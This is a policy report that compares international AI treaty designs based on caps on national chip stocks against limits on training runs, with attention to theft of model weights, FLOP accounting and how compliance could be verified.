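# Limiting chip stocks or limiting training runs: AI treaty designs when model weights can be stolen

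## Weights, chips and what a treaty can count

An international treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) could use two kinds of limit to restrict how powerful a state's AI becomes. It could ban or license training runs (the long computations that produce a new AI model) above a set size. Or it could limit the stock of specialized AI chips that a state holds, whatever the state does with them. Most published drafts combine the two. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, sets thresholds for the size of training runs and relies on chip tracking to verify compliance. Few proposals in the literature set only a national ceiling on chips.

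The choice between limiting chips and limiting training runs matters because states can steal trained models. A state that steals a model gets it without a training run, so a limit on runs does not apply. It still needs chips to use the model and more chip time to improve it.

### What a model consists of

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers and a fairly short program that combines them with an input. Engineers call the numbers weights, or parameters. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The program takes the text so far and does a series of multiplications and additions with the weights to compute a probability for every possible next token. All of the model's ability is in the weights, which RAND, an American research institute, describes as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities.

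Training sets these numbers, which start out random. The developer's computers feed in text, compare the model's guess for the next token with the actual one, and shift the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. After trillions of repetitions, the guesses are good. This first and longest phase is called pre-training.

Post-training adjusts a model's existing weights. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on examples of the desired answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and each update makes the successful behavior more likely. Distillation trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which passes on part of the stronger model's ability. Inference is the use of a model to get answers or actions, and it leaves the weights unchanged.

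Article II of the draft treaty that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defines a training run as any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters, including pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Copying a model's weights and running inference don't optimize parameters, so neither falls under this definition. Further training of a copied model does, as post-training.

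### An amount of arithmetic and a speed

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. The total number of FLOP in a training run measures the run's size. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a chip or a whole stock of chips can compute. A stock's FLOP/s limits how many FLOP it can perform in a given time, but doesn't show how many it has performed.

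The usual reference chip is the H100, made by the American company Nvidia. *Article II* defines one H100-equivalent as 990 trillion FLOP/s, or about 10^15, at 16-bit precision. Precision is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number, and chips work faster on shorter numbers. A developer could exploit this by switching formats to lower the official count, so the article uses either the 16-bit equivalent or the operations in the format the developer actually used, whichever is higher.

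A simple product connects the two units:

FLOP performed = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice. For large training runs, 40% is a reasonable round figure. At that rate, 10,000 H100s deliver 4 × 10^18 useful FLOP/s and take 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 289 days, to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP.

Inspectors with access to a building can count the chips in it, but to measure a past training run they have to establish which chips ran, for how long, at what utilization and on which job. The finished weights are little help, because the file contains no reliable record of how much computation produced it. Reinforcement learning is even harder to measure, because the model produces its attempts by inference and much of the chips' activity therefore looks like ordinary use.

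### Why weights travel and chips do not

A model with 1 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a file of about 1 terabyte. It fits on a portable drive and takes a little more than two hours to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) calls copying such files trivial for anyone with unthrottled access to them. But if the developer limits all outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, sending the same file takes about three months, which gives the defenders time to notice.

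A thief who has a model's weights has roughly what the public gets when a company releases a model openly. RUSI (2026), a British defense institute, explains that anyone who downloads a model's weights can run, fine-tune or inspect it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that many safeguards are in the weights themselves or in closely coupled layers, so a thief could remove them and pass on an unrestricted version.

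Unlike model weights, chips can't be duplicated by copying a file. A state that wants another H100 has to buy one for roughly $30,000 or manufacture one, which requires one of the world's most difficult industrial processes. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, so a million of them need about 700 megawatts before cooling, as much as a large power station supplies. States can smuggle chips, but they have to physically move each one.

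A thief who steals a model's weights never has to repeat the training investment, but still needs computing to run the model, because every answer takes as much arithmetic as an answer from the original. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in chip memory, makes the common claim that a competitor's marginal cost of reusing, fine-tuning or serving a stolen model is close to nothing. That is true of the training investment but not of the computing.

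### Whether developers can keep their weights

RAND's 2024 study introduced a scale of five security levels that most later assessments use. Level 1 stops amateur hackers, Level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insider threats, and Level 5 has to withstand the most capable state organizations. AI Frontiers describes these organizations as having more than 1,000 staff, including hackers, recruiters of agents and specialists who tamper with hardware before it reaches the victim.

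The leading developers are some way below that. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report of December 4, 2026, in which two people familiar with the matter put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the report. The objection casts more doubt on the exact rating than on the conclusion that the developers fall short. According to Faisal, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report places sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who use new chains of unknown software flaws, outside the scope of its safeguards, and says that no frontier developer meets the bar of protecting against them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* likewise rates frontier companies at about level 3.

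The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), however, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. A theft could still have gone unnoticed or unreported, since copying the weights leaves the original file in place and a state would have good reason to keep quiet about its copy. The breaches on record did not reach the weights. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors had obtained a credential that let them use Mythos Preview, then among its most capable models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route stayed open for several weeks, but that nobody took weights or breached the core networks. The contractors were using the model on Anthropic's chips, so they lost access when Anthropic closed the route,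 whereas someone who had stolen the weights would have kept the model.

Security could improve, but probably not fast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would take years, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says the same of robust protection against the most capable states. Part of the difficulty is that a model must be deployed to be useful. *CloakLM* notes that developers train on purpose-built clusters under tight control, whereas inference spreads the same unchanging weights across rented chips and shared data centers in many places. Sella Nevo, lead author of the RAND study, told AI Frontiers that there is no reliable way to keep attackers from extracting the weights of an AI system connected to the internet. He also thinks that the strictest rules need only cover the small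 groups who work directly with the weights, which makes level 5 less extreme than housing staff in a sealed town.

In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), Anthropic aims for high protection against "most attackers" but says it cannot assure any specific level of effectiveness against future ones. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some inference in isolated environments soon. It aims to broadly harden its internal systems by July 2027, but it thinks AI could plausibly automate much of top-tier research as early as the beginning of that year.

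For models at that stage, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security of roughly RAND level 4 across the industry, but the company says it cannot commit to that standard alone. The policy would let developers leave actors under a credible industry-wide safety regime off their list of threats. Under a treaty, members can safely worry less about theft by one another only if the treaty still restricts a member that steals weights.

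A model's abilities can also leak without anyone copying its weights. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI said that China-based AI companies were distilling American frontier models (Townsend, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, 2026). Distillation copies part of a model's behavior but not its weights, and the recipient has to train a model of its own. Methods can leak too. *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, mentions a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents on chip design. These cases don't prove that a determined state would succeed against any particular developer, but a treaty that works only if weights stay where they are relies on security that developers themselves do not claim to have.

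### Leakage-robust limits

A limit is leakage-robust to the extent that it still restricts what a state can do with AI after weights or methods have leaked to it. The less the leak adds to what the state can do under the same limit, the more robust the limit is.

On its own, that comparison would make a very loose limit look robust even if it restricted nothing, because a state that could already train anything it liked would gain little from a theft. A second comparison is therefore needed, between what the state can do after the leak with the limit in force and what it could do after the leak with no limit.

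What a state can do with AI depends on the quality of its best model, how much work it can get from that model (in tokens per day or copies running in parallel), and how quickly it can improve the model. Stolen weights raise the quality at once, and neither a limit on chips nor a limit on training runs prevents that. The amount of work and the speed of improvement depend on chips, which the theft does not supply. Leaked methods reduce the computation a task requires. For example, a training method that halves the FLOP needed for a given result lets 10,000 chips do what 20,000 did before. A ceiling on chips is therefore only partly robust to leaks, and less robust to leaked methods than to leaked weights.

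### State A, State B and model M

An invented case makes the comparison concrete. All of its figures are round numbers for illustration, not estimates of any real country or model.

State A trains a model, M, with 10^26 FLOP. M has 1 trillion parameters, of which 100 billion are active for each token. (Many large models use only part of their weights for each token, which reduces computation.) Inference takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition, so M uses about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. The computation used to train M could therefore run it for about 500 trillion tokens.

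State B steals M. It gets the complete file and the software to run it, while A keeps its own copy and may not notice the theft. B's chip ceiling is 16, 10,000 or 1 million H100-equivalents. *Article II* uses 16 as the size above which a single cluster counts as covered; as a ceiling for a whole nation, it is an extreme case. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests 10,000 as one possible threshold for monitoring data centers. The 1 million ceiling is close to a figure from CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, which calculated that a US export rule of January 2026 could let China acquire almost 900,000 H200-equivalents. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100.

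| B's ceiling (H100-equivalents) | Peak speed (FLOP/s) | FLOP in a year at 40% utilization | Time to train M from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6 × 10^16 | 2 × 10^23 | about 495 years |
| 10,000 | 10^19 | 1.3 × 10^26 | about 289 days |
| 1 million | 10^21 | 1.3 × 10^28 | about 3 days |

The last column shows the computing time that the theft saves B on the training run itself. With 16 chips, B could never have produced M on its own. With a million chips, the theft saves B three days, and B gains more from whatever it did not already know about A's methods, its data, and the results of all the experiments A ran before the final run.

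## Limits on training runs, and what they miss when weights are stolen

A training-run limit controls the creation of new models. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization, explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that they would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They chose to limit computation instead because a developer can calculate in advance how many FLOP a run will take, and larger runs have so far tended to produce more capable models.

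### From declaration to audit

Under the MIRI draft, a state must report any run above 10^22 FLOP to an international technical body before the run starts. The report includes all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The body's staff examine the data under supervision, since it can contain medical records or trade secrets. They also agree in advance on small changes the developer may make during training. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site then check that the code uses only methods from an approved list. Both must consent in writing, and either can refuse or demand changes. During the run, the body can ask for checkpoints (saved copies of the unfinished model) and order a pause if they show worrying abilities.

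Training runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. The draft bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, although the technical body can make exceptions for uses such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations.

Once a run has permission, someone has to check that it stays within its declared size. Inspectors can log which chips work on it and for how long, then multiply by speed and utilization to estimate the computation used. Counters inside the chips would be more exact. According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, H100s already have some, but they are debugging tools that an operator can reach through the chip's firmware. A purpose-built meter would hold an allowance of computation signed by a regulator, deduct each operation from it, and stop the chip when it ran out. No working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate that chip firms would need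 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that enough chips would have them only after another four years. For now, regulators depend on developers' own figures. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but the EU has no independent technical means of checking the number.

An audit after the run checks whether the developer reported it truthfully. For a proof of training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records which data it used in between. Anyone who starts from one saved copy and trains on the same data should arrive at the next copy, so an auditor can pick a few intervals and repeat them. The chips could also store a hash of the weights during the run, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the weights change. This would make it hard for the developer to invent a history afterwards. Repeating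 even 1% of the run for M still takes the auditor 10^24 FLOP, or about three days on 10,000 H100s.

Repeating a run also requires the developer's code, data and weights. Cryptographic proofs could check a run without revealing any of these, but they are too inefficient for large runs. So one proposal that Ansari reviews would do the check on a neutral cluster that both sides agree on. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls a facility that both rivals trust "a tall order", because the code and weights may be among a government's most sensitive secrets.

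*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight published designs. Four include approval of training by an authority, four include cryptographic proof of training and three include re-running, but none includes all three of these steps.

These checks confirm the runs that a developer has declared. To rule out undeclared ones, inspectors use compute accounting. The operator adds up the chip-hours it can explain and shows that the rest are too few for an illegal run. This is harder when the threshold is lower. A secret run of 10^24 FLOP would use only 0.8% of the computation that a cluster of 10,000 H100s performs in a year, so the operator would have to explain more than 99% of its chips' time. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take the whole cluster about eight years, so inspectors could almost ignore a site of that size unless it could pool its chips with other sites over a network.

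Even a treaty that limits only training runs therefore needs inspectors who know where the chips are. The inspectors use the chips as evidence of what a state has trained, but the treaty doesn't limit how many chips the state may own.

### Where the proposals draw the line

Four of the eight proposals set thresholds. Besides the MIRI draft, they are Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path*, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, all from 2025. The figures below come from Koopmanschap and Barten.

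| Proposal | Ban on training runs above | Lower threshold | Rule for post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP (approval and monitoring) | Ban above 10^23 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (license) | License for changes that raise capability, with no FLOP figure |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (license) | None |

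Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre also set ceilings in FLOP/s, which limit the speed of hardware and not the size of a run.

The highest proposed threshold for banning training runs is a thousand times the lowest. MIRI's researchers set theirs a little below the frontier of August 2025, when DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, had taken about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. They wanted to leave room for better training methods, which get more out of a run of any given size each year.

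Developers rarely publish such totals for their newest models, but in December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave an upper figure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) summarizes the disclosure. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Kaplan's remark that many used "considerably less" and adds that, according to a later clarification, the figure includes post-training.

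A ban at 10^27 FLOP would have stopped none of these models, though their developer would have needed a license for those above 10^25. The two lower bans would have stopped some of them, but "less than 10^26" is too imprecise to tell how many. The statement also covers only most of the year's models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to the post, noted that the largest, Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, may have used more. He considered 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5.0, which is still under the highest bans, and guessed about 1.5 × 10^27 for a larger successor. If he is right, a ban at 10^27 would start to stop models one generation from now.

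backslashN took the disclosure as bad news for any treaty that relies on verifying computation, because a state needs less hardware than people had thought to train a frontier model. Nesov answered that it depends on how much computation the more dangerous abilities require, which nobody outside the companies knows. In either case, a fixed line loosens over time. The MIRI draft cites a historical trend in which the computation for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in about two years and 10^24 in about four. MIRI would therefore also restrict research into better training methods.

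### The theft in the ledger

Suppose A and B both belong to a treaty with Miotti's and Aguirre's thresholds, which requires a license for training runs above 10^25 FLOP and bans those above 10^27. A declares the run that will produce M, obtains a license and passes the audit. The authority's ledger of each state's training runs now lists 10^26 FLOP for A and zero for B, which has trained nothing.

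If B then steals M, A's entry is still 10^26 and B's is still zero, and both are correct. An auditor who accounted for every chip-hour in B since the treaty began would find no illegal run, because copying a file does not optimize any parameters. B now has the model without having broken the training-run limit, though it may have broken A's espionage laws.

Better meters would not help, since B had no training run to measure. Inspections could even make theft easier. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body can request checkpoints and the finished model, so copies would exist outside the developer's systems. The draft forbids inspectors from taking data or storage devices out of a training facility and requires the body to maintain strong security, but MIRI lists leaks through verification among the plan's risks.

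A treaty could address this gap in at least three ways. It could set a separate threshold for post-training, count the base model's training compute toward a modified model's total, or ban running models that lack a license.

### A separate threshold for post-training

The MIRI draft bans post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of its limit for new models. It counts any further training of a pre-treaty model as post-training, however large the original run was.

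The case for such a threshold has grown stronger. When legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of a model's training computation, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Developers now rely far more on reasoning post-training, synthetic data (text that models write for other models to learn from) and distillation, and regulators often don't count the computation these use.

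B now has to break a rule to improve M by a large amount, but it can still do a lot of training within the 10^23 FLOP allowance. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, against two for inference, because it also requires calculating how to correct each weight. M has 100 billion active parameters, so training takes about 6 × 10^11 FLOP per token, and the allowance covers roughly 170 billion tokens. Removing a model's safeguards, or teaching it a specialist subject, usually takes a small fraction of that.

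B could also stay under the threshold by splitting its work. Ten runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each, with each continuing from the last, add up to nine times the threshold, though no single run crosses it. To catch this, the authority would have to add up successive runs on the same model. Under the MIRI draft, it would at least know about these ten runs, since each is above 10^22 FLOP. With reinforcement learning, B could record the model's attempts as ordinary inference, so that only the weight updates would be recorded as training.

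All of this concerns changes to M. B can also run the stolen model without any post-training, in which case B's entry stays at zero.

### Counting the base model's total

A stricter rule would add the original model's training compute to the total for every model derived from it. If B fine-tuned M with 10^22 FLOP, the result would count as 1.0001 × 10^26 FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten list no such rule among the policies in the eight proposals, so the analysis of it here is this report's own. The nearest existing practice, which Epoch AI describes as standard, is for regulators to add together the computation from two stages of training.

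With inheritance, B gains nothing by splitting a run. Under a ban at 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, M would exceed the limit from the start, so B could not lawfully train it further. Under a ban at 10^27, each modification would need a license, and B could add up to 9 × 10^26 FLOP before reaching the limit.

The authority would have to know that B's model comes from M, and B has a strong incentive to claim that it came from a small run or an old one. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so an inspector with both sets of weights could probably tell that the models are related. But A would have to give M's weights, or some usable part of them, to a body on which B may have a seat, and B would have to give the inspector access to its own model's weights.

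The rule would also burden honest users. Many companies adapt openly released models that took more than 10^24 FLOP to train. Under inheritance and a ban at that level, none of them could lawfully make even a trivial adjustment to these models. MIRI's threshold of 10^23 FLOP leaves room for such work, which is a reason to accept a looser rule.

Inspectors could try to measure the model itself. According to Kaplan, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Pachocki and Kaplan discuss it as a way for companies to pace themselves, but it also has an advantage for a treaty because a copied model's loss is the same whoever holds it, whereas B's training total for M is zero. But the measure leaves out whatever reinforcement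 learning adds, and inspectors could take it only if B showed them the model.

Inheritance, like the post-training threshold, applies only when somebody trains. As long as B only uses M, B adds no new entry to which the old total could be added.

### Banning the use of unlicensed models

A treaty could close that gap directly by forbidding states from running any model without a license. B's copy of M has no license, so B would break the rule as soon as it ran the model.

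Inspectors would then have to establish which models B is running. B makes no declaration for them to check, and inference produces no new weights to examine. *Article II* puts the combined memory of 16 H100s at 1,280 gigabytes, enough to hold M's weights, which take up about 1,000, so inspectors would have to account for groups of chips that small. Cloud companies can refuse to host an unlicensed model, as Ansari notes, but B would run M on its own chips.

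The tools that help to enforce a training-run limit are of little use here because they are designed to let inference through. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favors dividing chips into pods of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each pod and very slow ones outside. The slow links make large training runs impractical, since these need many chips to exchange large amounts of data at every step. The text a model produces is tiny by comparison and passes easily, whether the model is M or a licensed one.

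The same work suggests that inspectors record how much power chips draw while running an approved model, with the code open to inspection, and compare later readings with that baseline. But a stolen model with the same structure as the approved one would do nearly the same arithmetic and might draw nearly the same power. To tell them apart, inspectors would probably have to rerun samples of the chips' computations with the approved weights and check that the answers match, which again requires access to code and weights.

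*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers keeping the weights inside one well-guarded data center, and watching it closely, a promising way to monitor every copy of a model. This no longer works once the weights have been stolen. The remaining option is to find every group of chips in B that is large enough to run M and monitor what each one does. That might work, but it is a way of controlling chips and does not use the ledger of training runs. The MIRI draft would already have inspectors locate and monitor chips, but mainly to prevent prohibited training. Its developers write that controls on inference would require more invasive measures.

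### Distillation

B can also acquire much of M's ability without obtaining its weights. Suppose that A sells access to M, and B distills a trillion tokens of M's answers into a smaller model with 10 billion active parameters. The ledger records only the compute for B's training run, about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Generating the answers took another 2 × 10^23 FLOP, but this was inference on A's chips and does not count as training. Neither figure includes the 10^26 FLOP used to train M, which gave it the ability that B copied.

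The copy would be weaker than M, by an amount that depends on the task. The MIRI draft would also give inspectors a chance to notice, because the run is above 10^22 and they would see the training data. Under the other three proposals, the run falls far below every threshold.

A rule that students inherit their teacher's total would be hard to apply. The internet already contains a lot of AI-written text, so almost any new model learns partly from older ones, and the authority would have to decide how much of this text makes a new model count as an older one's student. A student's weights also do not resemble its teacher's, so inspectors could not trace the connection by comparing files.

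Distillation is one of several ways around a limit on run size that Ansari lists, drawing on work by Pistillo and Villalobos. A developer can also train a small model below the threshold and then add parameters to it. Or it can give a finished model more computation for each question, which often improves the answers and requires no training. Anyone who has stolen a model and owns enough chips can use this last method.

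### What an enforced limit still does

A training-run limit still has some use when weights can be stolen, because if every state observes a low limit, no state has a model like M to steal. The table shows how much computing time B would save by stealing the largest model that each ban allows, given the same three chip stocks as before and 40% utilization.

| Largest legal training run | B has 16 H100-equivalents | B has 10,000 | B has 1 million |
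|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | about 5 years | about 3 days | about 40 minutes |
| 10^25 FLOP | about 50 years | about 29 days | about 7 hours |
| 10^27 FLOP | about 5,000 years | about 8 years | about 29 days |

If the ban is set at 10^24 FLOP and B has 10,000 chips, stealing the weights saves B three days on a run that the treaty would have allowed anyway, subject to approval. B may gain more from A's data and methods, but the weights add little, so the limit is fairly robust to leakage. With a ban at 10^27 FLOP, the same theft saves B eight years of computing. The two highest ban thresholds in the published proposals are therefore the ones under which a theft saves the most computing.

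The argument holds only if the low limit applies everywhere. A state outside the treaty, or a member with an exemption, could train a model worth stealing. The MIRI draft allows its technical body to authorize runs above the ban's threshold for activities it considers safe, and the resulting models would need protection that the rest of the treaty does not provide.

A training-run limit also restricts what a thief can do after the theft. If B wants a successor to M, it needs another large run, and the limit still applies to that run. With a million H100-equivalents, B could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in three days. An enforced ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP would prevent that, whereas a generous ceiling on chips would not. Inspectors would have to detect the run quickly, but the inspection system would be designed to find such runs.

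B's stolen copy might weaken this protection over time. The MIRI draft warns that AI that can do much of AI research could find more efficient algorithms, which would offset hardware restrictions. If M were that capable, B could use it to improve training methods without declaring the work, then apply the results in runs below the threshold. MIRI's ban on such research would cover this, but inspectors would have to detect research done by a model as well as by people.

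### Models that predate the treaty

A low limit is weakest against models that exist before it takes effect. MIRI's researchers count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by the middle of 2025, and developers have trained many more since. If a treaty with that limit entered into force in 2027, A could well have M already. The ledger would not include M's training run, and B could still steal M. The low limit would also make M more valuable, because no state could lawfully train a replacement.

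States can get some of these models without stealing them. When a developer releases weights openly, any state can download them without adding to its training total. OpenAI did this in 2025 with gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, five times what the MIRI draft would allow. A treaty could make secrecy a condition of each new license, but it could not recall weights that people have already copied.

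The MIRI draft accepts that states cannot prevent people from using openly released models. It tries only to prevent large changes to them, which is the main purpose of the 10^23 threshold for post-training. That is a reasonable compromise if the existing models are not very dangerous without such changes. Its designers say that a treaty should come before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe through use alone, and that if such a model already exists, governments must control inference as well as training.

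## Caps on the chips a state holds

Training and inference run on the same hardware, so a ceiling on a state's chips restricts both. To enforce it, inspectors need to know how many chips the state has and how fast they are, but not which models it runs or where the weights came from. People who write about limiting hardware often mean something else, such as limiting the size of a single data center or the output of chip factories. Some use "compute cap" to mean a ban on large training runs.

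### Four kinds of hardware rule

A chip-stock cap limits the total stock of chips a state may hold. A state with a cap of 1 million H100-equivalents may keep them in one building or spread them across many. A cluster ceiling limits the combined speed, in FLOP/s, of chips that work together over fast links. A production cap limits how many new chips factories may make in a year. A monitored-site rule requires owners to keep their chips where inspectors can watch them, however many they have.

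Of these, only the chip-stock cap directly limits how much AI a state can run. A ceiling of 10,000 H100-equivalents per cluster would still let B own 100 clusters of that size, a million chips in all. B would struggle to combine them for one large training run, which is what the ceiling is meant to prevent. But M fits in the memory of 16 chips, so B could run copies of a stolen M on all 100 clusters.

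A production cap slowly limits the whole world's stock of chips. If factories make P chips a year and each chip lasts L years, the stock settles at P × L. With 2 million chips a year and a life of five years, that is 10 million chips, but one rich state could buy most of them. A monitored-site rule would let B keep adding chips as long as it reported them to the inspectors.

### What the published proposals contain

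Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals. The four that set thresholds combine these rules as follows.

| Proposal | Cluster speed that brings licensing or monitoring | Cluster speed banned | Production cap | Chips gathered in monitored sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 16 H100-equivalents | None | Yes | Yes |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None | None | Yes | No |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100-equivalents) | 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,000) | No | No |
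| Aguirre | 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000) | 10^20 FLOP/s (about 100,000) | No | No |

Koopmanschap and Barten have no category for caps on a country's total chip stock. They group similar policies together, so a draft could contain such a cap without it being visible in their categories. But a cap would do little without a number, and their list of thresholds gives no national total for any proposal.

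Under Miotti and colleagues' proposal, a cluster at either speed threshold in the table would take 10^8 seconds at full speed to reach the matching threshold for training runs (10^25 FLOP for a license, 10^27 for a ban). At 40% utilization, the largest legal cluster would need about eight years to reach the banned run size. Aguirre has the same limits on runs but allows clusters ten times as fast, which cuts the time to about 289 days. In both proposals, the cluster ceiling gives inspectors time to notice a forbidden run. Neither proposal limits how many clusters a state may build.

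Other proposals control who may buy chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI, but once certified, it could keep buying them.

The United States came close to national quotas in the last days of the Biden administration. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes export rules from that time that dictated which countries could import advanced chips, how many they could import, where they could deploy them and how they had to secure them. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rules. They differed from a treaty cap because the exporter imposed them on the importers, and because they covered only imports, so a state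 that made its own chips could have added those freely.

### Keeping the account

A chip-stock cap needs a running account for each state, with every entry in H100-equivalents:

stock next year = stock this year + production + imports − exports − retirements

Suppose B has a ceiling of 1 million and starts the year with 900,000. It makes 50,000, imports 250,000, exports 20,000 and retires 120,000. It ends the year with 1,060,000, so it must retire another 60,000 or cancel that many imports.

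Production is the easiest entry in a state's chip account to check today, because so few companies make the essential parts. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, according to the notes to the draft treaty that accompanies If Anyone Builds It. Two or three companies dominate the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. According to Belfield, many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three manufacturers, while each controlled item in nuclear trade has between 6 and 59 worldwide. The treaty would still have to specify when a chip enters the account. If it counted chips only after they were installed in a data center, a state could fill warehouses with new chips and stay under its ceiling. Counting each chip as soon as a factory finishes packaging it would prevent that.

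Inspectors can check every legal shipment between members by comparing one state's export record with the other's import record, but smuggled chips would appear in neither. Belfield would begin with a unique identity number for each advanced chip and a registry, then add random audits and records of every transfer.

Retirement is easier to fake, because an owner can write off a chip that still works and put it in storage. Inspectors would have to see the chip destroyed or take it away. According to the treaty notes, AI chips typically last only a few years, but that is partly because owners want faster ones. Under a binding cap, a faster chip uses up more of the allowance, so replacing old chips would mainly lower an owner's power bills. Many owners would probably keep their old chips longer.

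A cap also requires knowing how many chips each state holds at the start. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. That is a good start from public information, but the 4.5 million untraced chips are several times the ceiling in B's example. Members would have to declare their stocks and let inspectors check the declarations.

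A cap on the chips a state holds doesn't count its ability to make more. A state could stay exactly at its ceiling while it built factories, then leave the treaty and double its stock. The *If Anyone Builds It* treaty would presume approval for chip sales between members but not for sales of manufacturing equipment, because equipment can keep producing chips for many years after a state withdraws. A treaty with a stock cap would need a similar restriction.

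### The unit of count

If the treaty counted chips, a state could replace every old chip with one twice as fast and double its capacity without changing its total. Counting in H100-equivalents solves this, provided that a technical body publishes a conversion rate for each new chip model before anyone can buy it. Every state with a chip industry would lobby that body, because the rates would be worth money. A low rate for a Chinese chip, for example, would let China hold more of that chip.

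The body would also have to choose a number format for measuring a chip's speed, since inference can often use shorter, faster formats than training. US export rules handle this with a measure called total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in each format by the number of bits and takes the highest result. An H100 performs 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives a score of 15,840. At 8 bits it is twice as fast, so the score is the same. A chip that matched the H100 at 16 bits but ran eight times as fast at 4 bits as at 16 would score 31,680 and count as two H100s. A treaty that measured only 16-bit speed would count it as one, and a state that wanted to run a stolen model cheaply would buy as many as it could.

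A measure of arithmetic speed leaves out memory. The H100 and the H200 contain the same logic die, the part that does the arithmetic, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. But the H200 has six stacks of high-bandwidth memory instead of five, and the memory is a more advanced type, so it delivers roughly 40% more data per second. This makes the H200 better at inference, because a chip has to read the model's active weights from memory for each token, and the reading often takes longer than the arithmetic.

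One solution would be to compare each chip with an H100 on both arithmetic and memory speed and use the higher figure. An H200 would then count as about 1.4 H100s. CNAS calculated that China could acquire almost 900,000 H200s under the January 2026 export rule. Those would count as roughly 1.25 million H100s, which could put China over a ceiling of 1 million. But a state that used its chips mostly for training would lose allowance for memory speed it did not need.

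Consumer hardware is harder to include in a cap. If a gaming card is a tenth as fast as an H100, ten million of them in people's homes nominally equal a million H100s, but a government could not easily use them together on one model and inspectors could not count them. The *If Anyone Builds It* notes suggest identifying AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and specialized circuits for multiplying matrices, but offer this only as a description of current designs. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer chips out of their analysis, but warn that better hardware and training over slow connections would let the same amount of computation run on them.

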